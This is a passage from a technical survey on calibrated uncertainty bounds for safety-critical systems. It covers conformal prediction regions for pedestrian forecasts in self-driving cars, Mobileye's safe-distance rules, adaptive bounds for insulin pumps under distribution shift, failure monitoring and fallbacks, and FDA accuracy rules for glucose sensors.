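If each of ten regions has a 5% miss rate, the chance of at least one miss is 40% when the misses are independent, and it can be as high as 50%. Keeping the total at 5% means allowing each region only 0.5%, which takes at least 199 calibration paths instead of 19. A drive of 60 steps would take at least 1,199.

The regions also get wider. If errors follow the same bell curve in both directions on the ground, a circle with a 5% miss rate has a radius of 2.4 standard deviations. The radius grows to 3.3 standard deviations for ten steps and 3.8 for 60.

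Dividing the budget equally is safe however the misses are related, but it is more conservative than necessary when misses tend to occur together. A pedestrian who turns left when the model predicted a right turn will probably be outside the region for several steps in a row, and the sum counts each step as a separate failure. In the first experiment above, only 0.4% of cases had a miss, although the budget allowed 5%. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) gives the same reason for avoiding this kind of sum.

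Designers can avoid splitting the error budget across time steps if they accept a weaker guarantee. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) calibrates a separate region for each time step at the full stated coverage level. The regions grow for later steps, as they should, but the stated coverage applies to each step and not to the whole path.

#### One score for the whole path

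Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees*, keep the promise for the whole path without dividing δ. They give each calibration path a single score:

R = the largest value of (forecast error / σ) over all pairs of current and future times.

For each pair of times, σ is the largest error on the training paths. Scaling by σ keeps long-range errors from dominating the score. Multiplying each σ by the k-th smallest score, with k set for the full level 1 − δ, gives the radii. If σ is 0.4 m one second ahead and 2 m four seconds ahead, a score of 0.9 gives radii of 0.36 m and 1.8 m. For δ = 5%, 19 calibration paths are enough for finite radii, however many steps there are.

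In a test with three simulated pedestrians and a 90% target, these regions contained 973 of 1,000 paths, compared with 984 for the regions of Lindemann and colleagues. *Conformal Reachability* also uses one score per path, but with weights optimized to make the regions tighter.

A joint guarantee also keeps an earlier region for a future moment valid after a new forecast arrives, since all the regions hold together with probability 1 − δ. The pedestrian must be where the old and new regions overlap, so the planner only has to avoid the overlap. The area to avoid can shrink but never grow, and if a path exists at the start, one exists at every later step. In the same simulation, the planner of Lindemann and colleagues judged its destination safe at the start but unsafe two steps later, which left it without a path. The overlap method requires each plan to reach the end of the trip, so it suits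 a short maneuver better than a long drive.

#### Between the steps

All these guarantees apply only at the time steps. With two steps a second, a car at 10 m/s travels 5 m between them. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* (2026) covers the moments in between by assuming a maximum speed. If a pedestrian can't move faster than 2 m/s, a quarter of a second after a step they are at most 0.5 m outside that step's region. The same reasoning works backward from the next step, so the pedestrian must be where the two enlarged regions overlap.

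*Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) argues that real datasets of people's movements are often too small to split into training, calibration and test sets. It proposes training models to predict well-calibrated regions directly. This saves data, but without held-out calibration, the regions' coverage has no finite-sample guarantee.

### Worst-case distances at Mobileye

A car can also plan for the worst behavior it can reasonably expect from others, without estimating any probabilities. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a way to do this called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, developed at Mobileye, a self-driving technology company. It turns the legal duty of care into distances that a car must keep. The aim is for the car never to cause a crash and to be able to make up for reasonable mistakes by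 others. It can't avoid every crash, because a car surrounded by traffic has no escape if another car swerves into it.

When one car follows another, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2·b_own) − v_f² / (2·b_front),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by up to a during that time and then brakes at b_own or harder. The hardest braking it expects from the car ahead is b_front. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car needs.

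Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 3 m/s², b_own is 4 m/s² and b_front is 8 m/s². The distance is then 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 m. A planner can also use a statistical bound in this formula. If the sensors estimate the front car's speed at 20 m/s with a lower bound of 18 m/s, using the lower bound reduces the last term to 20.3 and increases the distance to about 48 m.

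| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| Lower bound of 18 m/s for the car ahead | 48 m |
| Car ahead may brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| Car ahead may stop instantly | 68 m |
| Own car can brake at 6 m/s² | 24 m |

If the gap becomes too short, the rear car must start braking at b_own or harder within the response time ρ, and keep braking until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car ahead, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) analyzes the distance rules with formal verification, for cars traveling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other in one lane. With the values above, two cars approaching each other at 20 m/s need about 136 m between them. These proofs don't show that the assumed limits are correct.

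A higher b_front is a safer assumption but makes the car drive more defensively. At the extreme, the car treats every vehicle ahead as stationary, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the values.

A bound from everyday driving is a poor substitute for b_front because emergency stops are rare, so a 95% bound on ordinary acceleration can exclude them all. In the example, a gap of less than 3 m would be enough if the car ahead never braked harder than 2.10 m/s², Lee and colleagues' stricter bound, but an emergency stop can be harder than that.

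The Mobileye paper also describes how a company treats uncertainty in planning. The safety rules use fixed limits on what others may do, without probabilities, and Mobileye deals with sensor errors separately. The company's target is a fatality probability of one in a billion per hour of driving, which would take about 30 billion miles to confirm.

Mobileye relies instead on at least two independent sensing systems for every object. If each fails in one hour out of about 32,000, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, establishing each rate would take about 95,000 hours of recorded driving without a failure, and the paper gives a similar figure of 100,000 hours. The argument assumes that failures are independent, but fog or low sun might cause both systems to fail at once. The paper describes a 2017 design, so it doesn't establish how Mobileye's current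 systems plan.

### When the regions leave no path

The regions around other road users can leave a car no room to pass. Suppose a car 2 m wide has to pass a pedestrian whose forecast position is in the middle of a road 7 m wide. The car fits on either side only if the region's radius is at most 1.5 m. If forecast errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 m in each direction, the radius is 1.2 m at a 5% miss rate, and the car can pass. At 0.5%, the rate needed for ten steps, the radius is 1.6 m and the car can't pass.

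Researchers call this the freezing problem. Waiting often solves it, because the prediction region for a given moment shrinks as that moment approaches. But waiting may not help in a steady crowd, where new pedestrians keep arriving, and stopping in traffic creates the same dangers as needless braking.

Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*, keep a path open by demanding less confidence for more distant moments. For a plan of length H, the required confidence at time t is

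c(t) = c_end + (c_start − c_end) · (1 − t/H).

They also prove that the chance of a violation along a path is at most the sum of the shortfalls, 1 − c(t), over its steps. If confidence falls evenly from 99% at the start to 80% at the tenth step, the shortfalls add up to more than 100%, so the bound gives no guarantee for that plan. The car replans after each step, so the distant regions matter less than this sum suggests, but the first steps of ten successive plans would still have shortfalls adding up to 29%. In a small simulation with three moving obstacles, the planner reached its goal, while a simpler version collided.

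### Calibrating the decision itself

If a model misjudges a pedestrian far behind the car, calibration counts a miss even though the error is harmless. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, skip the regions and adjust the decisions directly. A single number λ sets how boldly the system acts, and it changes after each step:

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η · (ε − ℓ(t)).

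Here ℓ(t) is the loss just observed, between 0 and 1, ε is the target for the average loss, and η is the step size. Suppose the loss is 1 when the car comes within 2 m of someone and 0 otherwise, and the target is 5%. Each close approach lowers λ by 0.95η and each clear step raises it by 0.05η, so one close approach cancels 19 clear steps.

The average loss over the first t steps then satisfies

average loss ≤ ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K) / t.

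The starting value is λ₁, and λ_safe is a setting cautious enough to keep the average loss within ε over any K steps in a row. Allowing K steps gives a car time to change course. Summing the updates shows that the average loss is exactly ε + (λ₁ − λ(t+1))/(ηt). The bound follows because λ can never fall more than Kη below λ_safe.

The result holds without exchangeability, even if the pedestrians try to defeat the system. But it requires a λ_safe to exist, which is hard to guarantee on a road where others can drive into the car. The bound is also loose at first. If (λ₁ − λ_safe)/η and K are both 10, the bound for a 5% target is 25% after 100 steps and 7% after 1,000.

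Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method with a simulated robot crossing a crowded scene from the Stanford Drone Dataset of overhead videos. In this test, λ multiplies a reward for staying away from people, so a larger λ means more caution. The target was an average distance of at least 2 m from the nearest person. One of the comparison planners steered the robot around conformal prediction sets that adapted as it moved.

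| Planner | Time to goal | Collision | Closest approach | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | Yes | 0.16 m | 4.1 m |
| Prediction sets, three settings | 24.7–27.2 s | Yes, in all three | 0.08–0.80 m | 4.6–5.2 m |
| Calibrated decisions, slowest adjustment | 20.0 s | Yes | 0.61 m | 3.3 m |
| Calibrated decisions, three faster adjustments | 16.2–17.4 s | No | 1.12–1.27 m | 3.6–4.0 m |
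| Always very cautious | Never arrived | No | 2.27 m | 6.3 m |

The planner with prediction sets often froze. After a forecast error, its sets grew, sometimes without limit, even when the pedestrian whose path was forecast wrongly was nowhere near the robot's route. Pedestrians then sometimes walked into the stationary robot, partly because the test used recorded video. Real people would usually walk around it.

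The calibrated decisions were faster and, with a large enough step size, avoided collisions. But the test used only one scene, start and goal, and the guarantee covers only the average. The planner that ignored people hit someone and still met the target, with an average distance of 4.1 m. The method adjusts to losses after they occur, so a car would need a loss that increases when a gap gets short, well before a crash.

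### When other road users react

Pedestrians may wait for a car that accelerates and step out in front of one that slows down. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the car's actions don't change what others do, which they consider approximately true if the car drives conservatively. When this assumption is false, data recorded under one style of driving don't represent how people behave under another. Insulin records have the same weakness, but in driving the problem is also circular, because the regions affect how the car drives, which affects how other people behave, and their behavior determines how large the regions should be.

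Binny and Dixit (2025) deal with this in *Who Moved My Distribution?* by running the planner, collecting new paths, recalibrating, moving the radii most of the way to their new values, and repeating these steps until the radii settle. A second version also retrains the forecasting model each time. They simulated a case with two vehicles, one of which used regions, and a case with three vehicles that all used them.

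| Simulation | Method | Positions outside regions | Collisions | Reached goal safely in 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, target 15% | No regions | – | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| | Calibrated once | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| | Recalibrated repeatedly | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| | Recalibrated and retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three vehicles, target 10% | No regions | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| | Calibrated once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
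| | Recalibrated repeatedly | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| | Recalibrated and retrained | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

Calibrating once made the regions much too large with two vehicles, which led to deadlocks, and much too small with three. A designer therefore can't tell in advance whether ignoring reactions will make a car too cautious or too bold. Repeated recalibration did better but narrowly missed its target with three vehicles, and its regions began to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds. Their safety guarantee applies only once the regions stop changing.

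Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, give a guarantee for every round, including the early ones. They start with a radius r large enough to be safe and measure the radius q that the current driving actually needs. Moving straight to q would change how the car drives, and so how pedestrians behave, so they add a margin for that change. If q is smaller than r, the new radius is

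(q + κ·r) / (1 + κ),

where κ limits how far pedestrians' paths can shift for each meter of change in the radius. With r = 2 m, q = 0.8 m and κ = 0.25, the next radius is 1.04 m. The reduction of 0.96 m can shift a pedestrian by at most 0.24 m, and 0.8 + 0.24 is exactly 1.04.

They simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, using a forecast that ignores this reaction. With 1,000 runs per round and a 90% target, the radius settled at about 0.78 m and coverage stayed on target. A radius calibrated only once, about 0.54 m, had coverage near zero. Recalibrating without the margin also brought coverage close to zero in the early rounds. These misses were not necessarily collisions, since the pedestrian was moving away. In a second simulation, with small drones, every method avoided all collisions, including the one calibrated only once.

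The guarantee depends on κ, which someone has to know or estimate. It also assumes that a small change in driving causes only a small change in what others do. That is doubtful at a crossing, where a slightly slower approach may make a pedestrian decide to cross. And at most real junctions, the same encounter does not happen 1,000 times between updates.

People also behave differently for reasons unrelated to the car, such as heavier traffic or poor visibility. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (*When Environments Shift*, 2026) train a generative model on data from several conditions. While driving, the car measures the current condition, generates synthetic forecast errors for it, and uses them to calibrate its regions. An extra margin covers the difference between synthetic and real errors. This margin can be smaller than one that has to cover every condition at once.

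They tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor with two other moving agents and ten increasingly different environments, five of which the generative model had not seen. The car identified the environment from the other agents' average sideways speed. With the margin, the regions met the 90% target in all ten environments. Without the margin, or with a single fixed calibration, the car had safety violations when it followed its first plan to the end, though replanning prevented many of them. Planning took 42 milliseconds per step without the synthetic data and up to half a second with it, which may be too slow for a simulation step of an eighth of a second. The method works only if the car can measure what has changed. For example, if drivers started braking harder but their sideways movement stayed the same, the car would keep using the old regions.

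## Preparing for bounds that fail or are too wide to act on

A bound that passed its tests can still fail for a kind of patient who was rare in the calibration data, or after conditions change. It can also be valid but so wide that no dose or path can be shown to be safe. Designers of pumps and cars need to plan for both problems.

### The limit that no method escapes

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) shows that, without further assumptions, any method that guarantees conditional coverage must produce intervals of infinite average width.

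Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose that one case in a million has a particular combination of age, weight and recent glucose readings, and that glucose in those cases always falls to 20 mg/dL. A sample of 1,000 cases has at most a 0.1% chance of including one, so the data almost always look the same whether or not this pattern exists. If it exists, the interval for this combination must contain 20 at least 95% of the time. If it doesn't, the interval must still contain 20 at least 94.9% of the time, because the data are almost the same. The same argument applies to 400 mg/dL or any other value, so the interval has to include nearly every possible value.

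An assumption that similar patients have similar outcomes would rule out such spikes, but the data alone can't prove it.

Barber and colleagues also studied a weaker goal, 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. A bound with 99.5% overall coverage achieves this, because even if all its misses fall in one tenth of the cases, the miss rate there is only 5%. They prove that no method can achieve this goal with intervals that are substantially narrower on average. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution, raising overall coverage from 95% to 99.5% increases the margin on a glucose forecast from 25 to 39 mg/dL, so a forecast of 90 gives a lower bound of 51 instead of 65.

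### Coverage for groups named in advance

Designers can still guarantee coverage within groups chosen in advance if they calibrate each group separately. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) groups driving this way, into lane changes, intersections, roundabouts and normal driving.

The main drawback of calibrating a separate bound for each group is that it requires more data. A finite 95% bound needs at least 19 calibration cases in each group. Five yes-or-no characteristics create 32 groups, which require 608 cases in total if the groups are equally common. If a group makes up only 1% of cases, the total sample must be about 1,900 for that group to contain 19. The system must also be able to identify the group when it makes the forecast. For example, a pump can use a wider margin after exercise only if it has data showing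 that the patient exercised.

Overlapping groups are harder to handle. A child who exercised this evening belongs to the groups for children, exercise and evenings. Barber and colleagues use the largest margin from any group the case belongs to, so if those groups had margins of 30, 45 and 25 mg/dL, the child's margin would be 45. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) notes that this can make margins much wider than necessary and take too long to compute. It improves on an alternative that fits an adjustment for each group by quantile regression, then adds up the adjustments that apply. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends group coverage, under additional conditions, to groups defined by characteristics the system can't observe.

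Rare groups have weaker protection when the designer has only one calibration set. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves a limit on how far a group's coverage can fall short, and this limit is inversely proportional to the group's share of cases. The limit for a group with a 2% share is therefore five times the limit for one with a 10% share.

### What happens to coverage when conditions change

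Group coverage doesn't help if the new cases come from a different population. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested kidney disease models on hospital patients from a different source than the calibration data. Coverage fell sharply, but two of the models still gave a single answer for at least 99% of patients. With coverage of 24%, about three quarters of those answers were wrong.

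A change in conditions can also make bounds too wide. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) calibrated regions for road users moving below 5 m/s in the nuScenes driving dataset, then applied them to faster road users.

A third test concerns image recognition, which self-driving cars also depend on. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calibrated an image classifier on clean photographs and then added noise, blur or fog.

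| Test | Stated coverage | Coverage in familiar conditions | Coverage in new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease, new hospital patients | 90% | 97% | 22–25% |
| Road users, faster than in calibration | 90% | 89.7% | 99.8% |
| Photographs, strongest added noise | 90% | 90.1% | 50% |

The driving result means that prediction errors were larger at low speed than at high speed. If the researchers had calibrated at high speed instead, the regions would have been too small at low speed, so the result does not show that such regions are safe under every change of speed.

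In the same paper, the researchers recalibrated the regions on half the data from each of five scenes that were new to the forecasting model. Coverage then averaged 90.9%, which mainly shows the value of local calibration data.

If a designer can set an upper limit on how much conditions might change, a wider margin can allow for that change. Long and colleagues analyze a model in which each error may grow by at most η and a share ρ of cases may change in any way. The designer raises the coverage level by ρ and adds η to the margin. For the glucose bound, with η = 5 mg/dL and ρ = 2%, the new margin would be the 97% margin of 28 mg/dL plus 5, or 33 mg/dL (ignoring the small correction for sample size). Someone still has to choose η and ρ. In the image test, values chosen for the mildest corruption gave reliable coverage at the two mildest of five levels but not at the strongest.

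### Adjusting the bound after each outcome

Adaptive conformal inference doesn't require a limit on the change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the miscoverage rate after every outcome:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ · (α − error(t)).

α is the target miss rate, α(t) is the miss rate used for the current bound, and error(t) is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. The step size γ sets how fast the bound adjusts. A miss lowers α(t) and widens the next bound, while a success narrows it slightly.

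Suppose a pump has a target miss rate of 5% and a step size of 0.01, so each miss lowers α(t) by 0.95 percentage points and each success raises it by 0.05. The table assumes that past errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 mg/dL. However, the patient has started a new exercise routine, and glucose now often falls much further than forecast.

| Step | α(t) | Margin (mg/dL) | Actual fall below forecast (mg/dL) | Error | α(t+1) |
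|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 24.7 | 10 | 0 | 5.05% |
| 2 | 5.05% | 24.6 | 35 | 1 | 4.10% |
| 3 | 4.10% | 26.1 | 40 | 1 | 3.15% |
| 4 | 3.15% | 27.9 | 20 | 0 | 3.20% |
| 5 | 3.20% | 27.8 | 38 | 1 | 2.25% |

After three misses in five steps, the next margin is 30.1 mg/dL, an increase of only 5.4 mg/dL, and would still have been too small to cover any of the three misses. Three more misses in a row would push α(t) below zero. The bound would then be infinite, and the pump could give no insulin until about an hour of successful five-minute forecasts had brought α(t) back up.

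With a larger step size, the bound would adjust faster but also swing more between too wide and too narrow. The forecast horizon also delays the adjustment. If the pump forecasts an hour ahead every five minutes, it issues 12 more forecasts before it can detect that the first one missed.

The method does come with a guarantee that needs no assumptions about the data. Over T steps, the observed miss rate differs from the target by at most

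(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT),

where α₁ is the starting value. The proof adds up the updates and uses the fact that α(t) always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. In the pump example, the limit is 96/T. After 1,000 forecasts, or three and a half days, the miss rate could still be as high as 14.6%. After 10,000 forecasts, or about five weeks, it could be at most 6%.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock-market volatility with a target coverage of 90%. Bounds with a fixed α failed badly for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive bounds performed well for all 12 stocks. For the four shown in detail, coverage over two-year windows varied no more than expected by chance.

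Adaptive bounds correct their average miss rate only after misses have occurred, and they allow misses to cluster in the most dangerous hours. An insulin pump could meet its 5% target with no misses for most of the day and many after exercise. This is more serious for a patient, who may not recover from severe low blood sugar, than for an investor, who can make up for a bad week later. The conformal decision rule for robots in the previous section has the same weakness. Adaptive bounds are better suited to slow changes, such as an aging sensor, than to sudden danger, and they still need a separate limit on the worst action the system can take.

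### Reweighting for a known shift

If designers know how the new cases differ from the old ones, they can correct the bounds before any misses occur. They give each calibration case the weight

w(x) = (how common x is among new cases) / (how common x is among calibration cases)

and take a weighted quantile of the errors, as in the correction for past dosing decisions. Suppose 10% of a car's calibration drives were in rain, but half of its drives in a new city will be. Each rainy drive then has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each dry one 0.5/0.9 = 0.56.

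Tuwani and Beam (2023), in *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, tested this on intensive-care records from US hospitals. They took models from one hospital and used them at another to predict death, eight types of illness, and the remaining length of stay. To estimate the weights, they trained a classifier to tell which hospital a patient came from. If the data include equal numbers of patients from both hospitals, a patient with an estimated 80% chance of being from the new one gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

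| Prediction | Transfers below 90% coverage, unweighted | Transfers below 90%, weighted | Average width, unweighted | Average width, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 63% | 5% | 1.31 labels | 1.64 labels |
| Type of illness | 78% | 27% | 4.85 labels | 6.81 labels |
| Remaining stay | 60% | 10% | 7.9 days | 33.97 days |

The unweighted failure rates look worse than they are, because even a sound method would fall slightly below its target in nearly half of such tests by chance. But some transfers fell short by as much as 30 percentage points, which chance is unlikely to explain. Weighting restored coverage in most transfers but made the intervals much wider, and a hospital can't plan beds around an interval 34 days wide.

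Reweighting also assumes that patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same chance of each outcome in both places. If this is false, the weights don't correct for the difference in outcomes. When *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* applied models of pancreatic cancer to a new group of patients, one conformal method had 84.7% coverage with and without the weights, against a target of 95%. Reweighting also can't correct for conditions missing from the calibration data, such as snow for a car calibrated only in a warm climate.

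### Noticing a failure in use

#### Counting misses

A device can count how often outcomes fall outside its bounds. Suppose a pump checks blocks of 100 forecasts and raises an alarm if more than 10 miss a 95% bound. If misses are independent and the true miss rate is 5%, about 1.1% of blocks trigger a false alarm. With a forecast every five minutes, that is roughly one false alarm a month. The table shows the probability of an alarm when the bound has failed.

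| True miss rate | Chance of an alarm in one block |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 20% | 99% |

The alarm reliably detects a fourfold increase in misses, but each block takes more than eight hours to collect, and a doubling often goes unnoticed for longer. Failures in small groups of forecasts take longer still to detect. If the hours after hard exercise account for 10.7% of forecasts, the pump takes more than three days to collect 100 of them.

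The kidney disease paper recommends using coverage as an immediate warning that a model is outside its valid domain. The warning can be immediate only if the outcomes are already known, and in a slow disease they may take months to appear.

#### Signals that don't need outcomes

Some signs that bounds are failing appear before the outcome is known. *The dashboard says "perfect"* tested conformal prediction on computer network attacks from a different year. Coverage for the standard model fell from 90% to between 15% and 38%. The share of cases without a single predicted answer rose from about 10% on familiar data to between 42% and 85%. An operator could have seen this rise without knowing which alerts were real.

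This signal would have failed for the kidney patients, because those models kept giving single answers, most of which were wrong. A monitor also needs to check the inputs. *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* compared 789 lymphoma samples with the original data and found a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). The conformal model flagged 112 of the 129 samples the ordinary model misclassified. To judge the benefit, a laboratory would also need to know how many correctly classified samples the conformal model flagged, since experts have to review those too.

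Tuwani and Beam's hospital classifier can serve as another such test. It distinguished patients from different hospitals with an average score of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But different inputs do not always lower coverage. In the nuScenes test, the road users were clearly faster, yet coverage rose.

#### Checking the sensor

A faulty sensor can make both the forecast and its bound wrong. If a glucose sensor reads 40 mg/dL too high, a typical model will shift the forecast and the lower bound up together, and the interval will be no wider than usual. A pump should therefore check for values that are frozen, missing or changing faster than glucose can, and occasionally compare the sensor with a fingerstick test. A car can compare its camera with its radar. These comparisons work best when the two measurements can't fail for the same reason.

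### When the bound is too wide to act on

Kompa and colleagues recommend that medical models be able to abstain when a prediction is too uncertain. In 2021, four of the most widely cited recent medical models could not do this. One rule for when to abstain assigns a loss of 0 to a correct answer, 1 to a wrong answer and c to abstaining. The model should then abstain when its chance of being wrong is greater than c. If c is 0.1, the model answers only when its chance of being right is at least 90%.

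The right value of c depends on what happens after the model abstains. A device has four main choices:

| Choice | Insulin pump | Car | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a default action | Return to the programmed basal rate | Slow down and leave a longer gap | Glucose is already falling, or a truck is close behind |
| Gather more data | Ask for a fingerstick test | Edge forward for a better view | The patient is asleep, or there is no time |
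| Hand over to a person | Alert the patient or a caregiver | Ask the driver to take over | Nobody is paying attention |
| Stop | Suspend insulin | Pull over and stop | The suspension lasts for hours, or the car is in a traffic lane |

More data are worth waiting for when they could change the decision. Kompa and colleagues retrained a heart disease model on 1,000 resampled datasets. One patient's estimated risk averaged 55%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points, and another's averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 15.3 points. A doctor might accept the first estimate and order more tests for the second patient.

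Handing a decision to a person works only if that person has enough time and few enough cases. A car at 30 m/s travels 300 m while a driver spends ten seconds working out what is happening, so it must be able to drive safely until then. In a clinic, a rise in the abstention rate from 10% to 85% would leave experts with 8.5 times as many cases to review.

Stopping needs a time limit when the harm from doing nothing builds up. The MiniMed 640G follows this principle by limiting insulin suspensions to two hours. An autonomous car should plan its stop early enough to reach a safe place. It can't use the same time limit rule, because starting again after a fixed time might be worse than staying put.

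### A controller that switches to a fallback

*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) describes a driving controller that switches to worst-case planning when its forecasts look unreliable. Ten small neural networks predict where a pedestrian will go. When their predictions are similar, the car plans around the average. If the predictions differ by more than a set threshold, the car ignores them and avoids every place the pedestrian could reach at an assumed maximum speed.

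The researchers used conformal prediction to set the threshold so that about 4% of ordinary cases would exceed it. This limits false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee that the networks will disagree when a pedestrian does something unusual, because they could all make the same mistake.

Contreras and colleagues simulated a car approaching a crosswalk, with 20 runs for each method. In the ordinary case, the pedestrian followed a recorded path. In the other, the pedestrian behaved normally for 1.3 seconds and then ran straight at the car.

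| Controller | Got past an ordinary pedestrian | Avoided the pedestrian who ran at the car |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts only | 70% | No |
| Forecasts with 95% regions | 60% | No |
| Forecasts with fallback | 60% | Yes |
| Worst case only | Never reached its goal | Yes |

The controller with 95% regions, which used the method of Lindemann and colleagues, failed because someone who runs at a car is not exchangeable with the pedestrians in the calibration data. The fallback prevented these collisions and only slightly reduced success in ordinary driving, from 70% to 60%, a difference of two runs in 20. But no collisions in 20 runs is compatible with a collision rate of up to 14%.

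The detector raised false alarms in 4.4% of ordinary cases and caught 91.3% of the unusual ones. With a much larger forecasting model and real traffic data, it caught 211 of 230 altered paths (91.7%) but flagged 869 of 6,230 ordinary ones (13.9%). The false-alarm rate was higher partly because a single flagged moment flagged the whole path.

At those rates, if one pedestrian in 1,000 behaved this way, the car would make about 150 unnecessary switches to the fallback for each correct one. The fallback therefore has to be tolerable as a routine way of driving. Contreras and colleagues acknowledge that their fallback may be too conservative in dense traffic, where the area pedestrians could reach may soon cover the whole road.

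### People who decide from prediction sets

When a device hands a decision to a person, it can also show them its prediction set. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a small set could focus a doctor's attention on a few diagnoses, and that a large one may prompt the doctor to gather more evidence. But the paper calls the value of these sets for human decisions "elusive", because coverage has no clear connection to what the person is trying to achieve.

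Their main objection is that a set doesn't show how likely each item is. Suppose a doctor sees the set {melanoma, psoriasis} for a photo of a patient's skin, and missing a melanoma is 20 times as harmful as a needless referral. The doctor should refer the patient if the chance of melanoma is above 1/21, or about 5%. The same set could appear whether that chance is 40% or 3%, so the doctor can't make this decision from the set alone. Calibrated probabilities would be enough, although they are harder to obtain. The max-min rule would also give the doctor an answer, but it only suits one who wants to guard against the worst case.

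Users may also read too much into the coverage figure. Hullman and colleagues cite applied papers that describe marginal coverage as "personalized" or "individualized" uncertainty, when it is an average over many cases. Doctors may have information that the model lacks, such as how a patient looked last week. Prediction sets with 90% coverage overall may have much lower coverage among patients for whom the doctor has reason to doubt them.

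Experiments that test whether such displays help people often count how many final answers are correct. Hullman and colleagues argue that this is a poor measure because a sensible decision can turn out badly by chance and accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Suppose 30 of 100 patients with similar photographs have melanoma and the other 70 have psoriasis. A doctor who diagnoses psoriasis every time is right in 70% of cases, and one who treats every case as melanoma is right in 30%. If missing a melanoma is again counted as 20 times as harmful as treating psoriasis as melanoma, the first doctor's mistakes add up to 600 units of harm and the second's to 70. An experiment that measured only accuracy would rate a display higher for leading doctors to the more harmful choice.

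An interval can also leave out the probability a decision depends on. A patient deciding at bedtime whether to eat a snack would find the chance of glucose falling below 70 mg/dL more useful than a 90% interval of 65 to 115 mg/dL.

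## What standards and regulators require before deployment

Even after its bounds pass its own tests, a manufacturer needs FDA permission to sell an insulin pump in the United States, and many countries also require approval for driverless cars. The binding US rules for insulin dosing set limits on sensor accuracy and require clinical evidence, but not calibrated uncertainty for individual forecasts. The UN's new rules for automated driving rely mainly on the manufacturer's overall argument that its vehicle is safe. The FDA has come closest to requesting uncertainty for single predictions, in a document that was still a draft in October 2026.

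Regulations, guidance and technical standards differ in legal force. Regulations bind manufacturers. FDA guidance gives only the agency's current thinking, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. Draft guidance carries even less weight. Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

### The accuracy rule for glucose sensors

The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) added section 862.1355 to Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The section sets conditions for glucose sensors that send their readings to other devices, including automated insulin dosing systems. The agency first applied these conditions in 2018, to Dexcom's G6 sensor. A new sensor that meets them can usually reach the market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. A sensor that doesn't meet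 them falls into the highest risk class by default and needs full premarket approval.

The manufacturer must compare the sensor with laboratory blood glucose measurements in a clinical study. For adults, it calculates the percentage of readings within a given error, and the lower one-sided 95% confidence bound on that percentage must exceed a limit:

| Sensor reading (mg/dL) | Error allowed | Lower confidence bound must exceed |
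|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | 15 mg/dL | 85% |
| Below 70 | 40 mg/dL | 98% |
| 70 to 180 | 15% | 70% |
| 70 to 180 | 40% | 99% |
| Above 180 | 15% | 80% |
| Above 180 | 40% | 99% |
| Whole range | 20% | 87% |

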